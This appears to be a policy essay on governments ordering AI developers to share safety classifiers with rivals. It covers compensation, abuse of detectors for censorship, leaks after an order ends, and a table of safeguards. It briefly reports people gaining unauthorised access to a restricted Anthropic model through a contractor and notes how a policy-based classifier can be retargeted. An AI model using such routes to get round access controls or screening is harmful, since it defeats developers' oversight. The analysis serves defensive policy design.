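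A simple calculation suggests that the frequency of orders matters most. Suppose Arden expects to lose $20 million if it is ordered to share a new tool and to receive $8 million in compensation, leaving a net loss of $12 million. If it thinks there is a 5% chance of an order, its expected loss is $600,000, which is small for a tool that costs $12 million to build. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is $6 million, and Arden might build something cheaper. Full compensation would remove the financial loss in both cases.

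Recipients may also wait for someone else to build the tools. If Cole expects to get Arden's tool in an emergency for an equal $4 million share of the cost, it appears to save $8 million by not building its own. Cole would be unprotected in the meantime, but the resulting losses might fall mostly on hospitals. A statute could discourage this by requiring every developer to meet a minimum standard for detection and charging recipients more if they had neglected detection.

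### Abuse by the state

A detector trained to recognize one kind of forbidden request can usually be retrained to recognize another. This possibility dominated the debate over Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to have iPhones check photos being uploaded to iCloud against hashes of known child abuse images. Apple would accept a hash only if child-safety organizations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple staff would learn of matches only after one device had about thirty, and an employee would review them before anyone contacted the authorities.

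Critics worried about what governments would ask Apple to look for next. EFF, a digital rights group, joined more than 90 other organizations in warning that the technology would be "used to censor protected speech". Fortune (2021) reported fears that authoritarian governments would demand searches for content they disliked, whatever Apple promised. Abelson and colleagues argued that the safeguards depended on Apple's ability to resist pressure, and pointed out that Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company. The two-jurisdiction rule wouldn't help if allied governments submitted the same list.

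In December 2022, Apple abandoned its plan to scan for child sexual abuse images. In a letter to the child-safety group Heat Initiative, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and that a system built for one government might have to serve others. Sarah Gardner, who ran the group, had argued that the plan would have removed millions of abuse images and respected the privacy of the survivors shown in them. The risk that a tool will be abused has to be weighed against the harm it would prevent.

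The Apple debate applies only partly to AI. Apple wanted to search personal devices, whereas Birch already screens requests that customers send to its servers, so an order to improve that screening wouldn't give the state a new place to look. But text classifiers can cover a much wider range of subjects than hashes of known photos, and the operator of a policy-based tool such as gpt-oss-safeguard can change what it flags by rewriting a few sentences of its policy.

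Governments have misused filters in this way. In 2009, China ordered computer makers to supply new PCs with Green Dam, a program it advertised as a pornography filter. Abelson and colleagues explain that it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. The program was so badly written that any website its users visited could take control of their computers.

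A sharing order could specify the exact harm the tool may look for and require a new order for any change. Independent testers could send the tool harmless political and religious requests to check that it ignored them. Birch should also send the tool's alerts to its own staff, and the police should use ordinary legal procedures to obtain customer records.

These checks conflict with secrecy. Abelson and colleagues argue that people can't hold a scanning system to account unless they can see what it scans for, but publishing Arden's examples would help attackers. Vetted auditors could examine the tool in confidence, though the public would then have to trust them.

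A government could also use an order to punish Arden. Anthropic accused the Pentagon of using a supply-chain designation to punish it in 2026. Officials could force Arden to give its best tool to a favoured competitor and present this as a safety measure. This would be harder if the law required them to apply the same technical test to every developer's tool and publish their reasons after the incident.

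### Knowledge after the order ends

When a licence to make a vaccine expires, the manufacturer has to stop its production line, and an inspector can check that it has. The EU's crisis licence, which ends automatically, relies on this. Expiry works less well for Arden's classifier, because Birch would still have copies of the files, any new detector trained on them, and engineers who understood why both worked.

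Birch could delete the files, but Arden couldn't be sure that no copy survived. A court could also make Birch delete its new detector, which would protect Arden's investment but leave Birch's customers less safe.

Sometimes the important knowledge is a single fact. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists working in America in 1940 withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Similarly, Birch's engineers might need only one conversation to learn which approaches Arden had tried and abandoned.

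The risk of a leak also continues after the order. If six holders each keep a copy for five years, and each has the same independent 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 45%. For Arden alone it would be about 10%. A classifier becomes less useful to attackers as it ages, but a dangerous biological answer in its training data may remain just as useful.

A more realistic law could set separate rules for each thing Birch keeps. It could require Birch to delete the training data, let it keep the new detector for an ongoing fee, and prohibit its engineers from using Arden's methods in other products. The last rule would be hard to enforce, so few engineers should see the methods in the first place.

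### What the safeguards reduce

The table compares seven safeguards. Under escrow, an independent custodian holds a copy of the tool and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. A secure facility lets Birch's engineers work with Arden's files on isolated computers without taking copies away.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Leaked files and lasting transfer of know-how | Arden handles Birch's conversations, and its failure affects everyone |
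| Escrow | A source developer hiding or delaying its tool | Another holder, with a copy that goes out of date |
| Secure facility | Copying of dangerous or private data | Slower work, and engineers remember what they see |
| Named recipients | Careless leaks and the spread of know-how | A named person may be dishonest or hacked |
| Audit | Surveillance, censorship and unauthorised reuse | It often finds abuse only after the event |
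| Deletion | Leaks and reuse after the order | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Judicial review | Punitive or excessive orders | Delay, and judges who depend on technical experts |

Hosted access reduces leakage the most but isn't completely secure. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a small group on the chat service Discord had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, partly because one member worked for a contractor. According to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, the group used an outside vendor's systems, and Anthropic said it had revoked the access. Arden couldn't do the same with a classifier that had already been copied.

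Escrow is most useful against the incentive to hide a tool, because Arden would have to deposit it before anyone knew which company would need it. The custodian could also test that the tool worked. But if the custodian held every developer's detector, a single break-in could expose them all. It would be safer for each developer to keep its own encrypted copy and give the custodian only the key.

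Officials can also vary what each recipient gets. After the SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stopped offering Chinese participants sample attack code and now gives them "a more general written description", only when the fix is released, according to Windows Central. A sharing order could likewise give Birch's vetted engineers the classifier but give Cole only hosted access if its security were poor. But the company with the weakest security may also be the one that most needs help.
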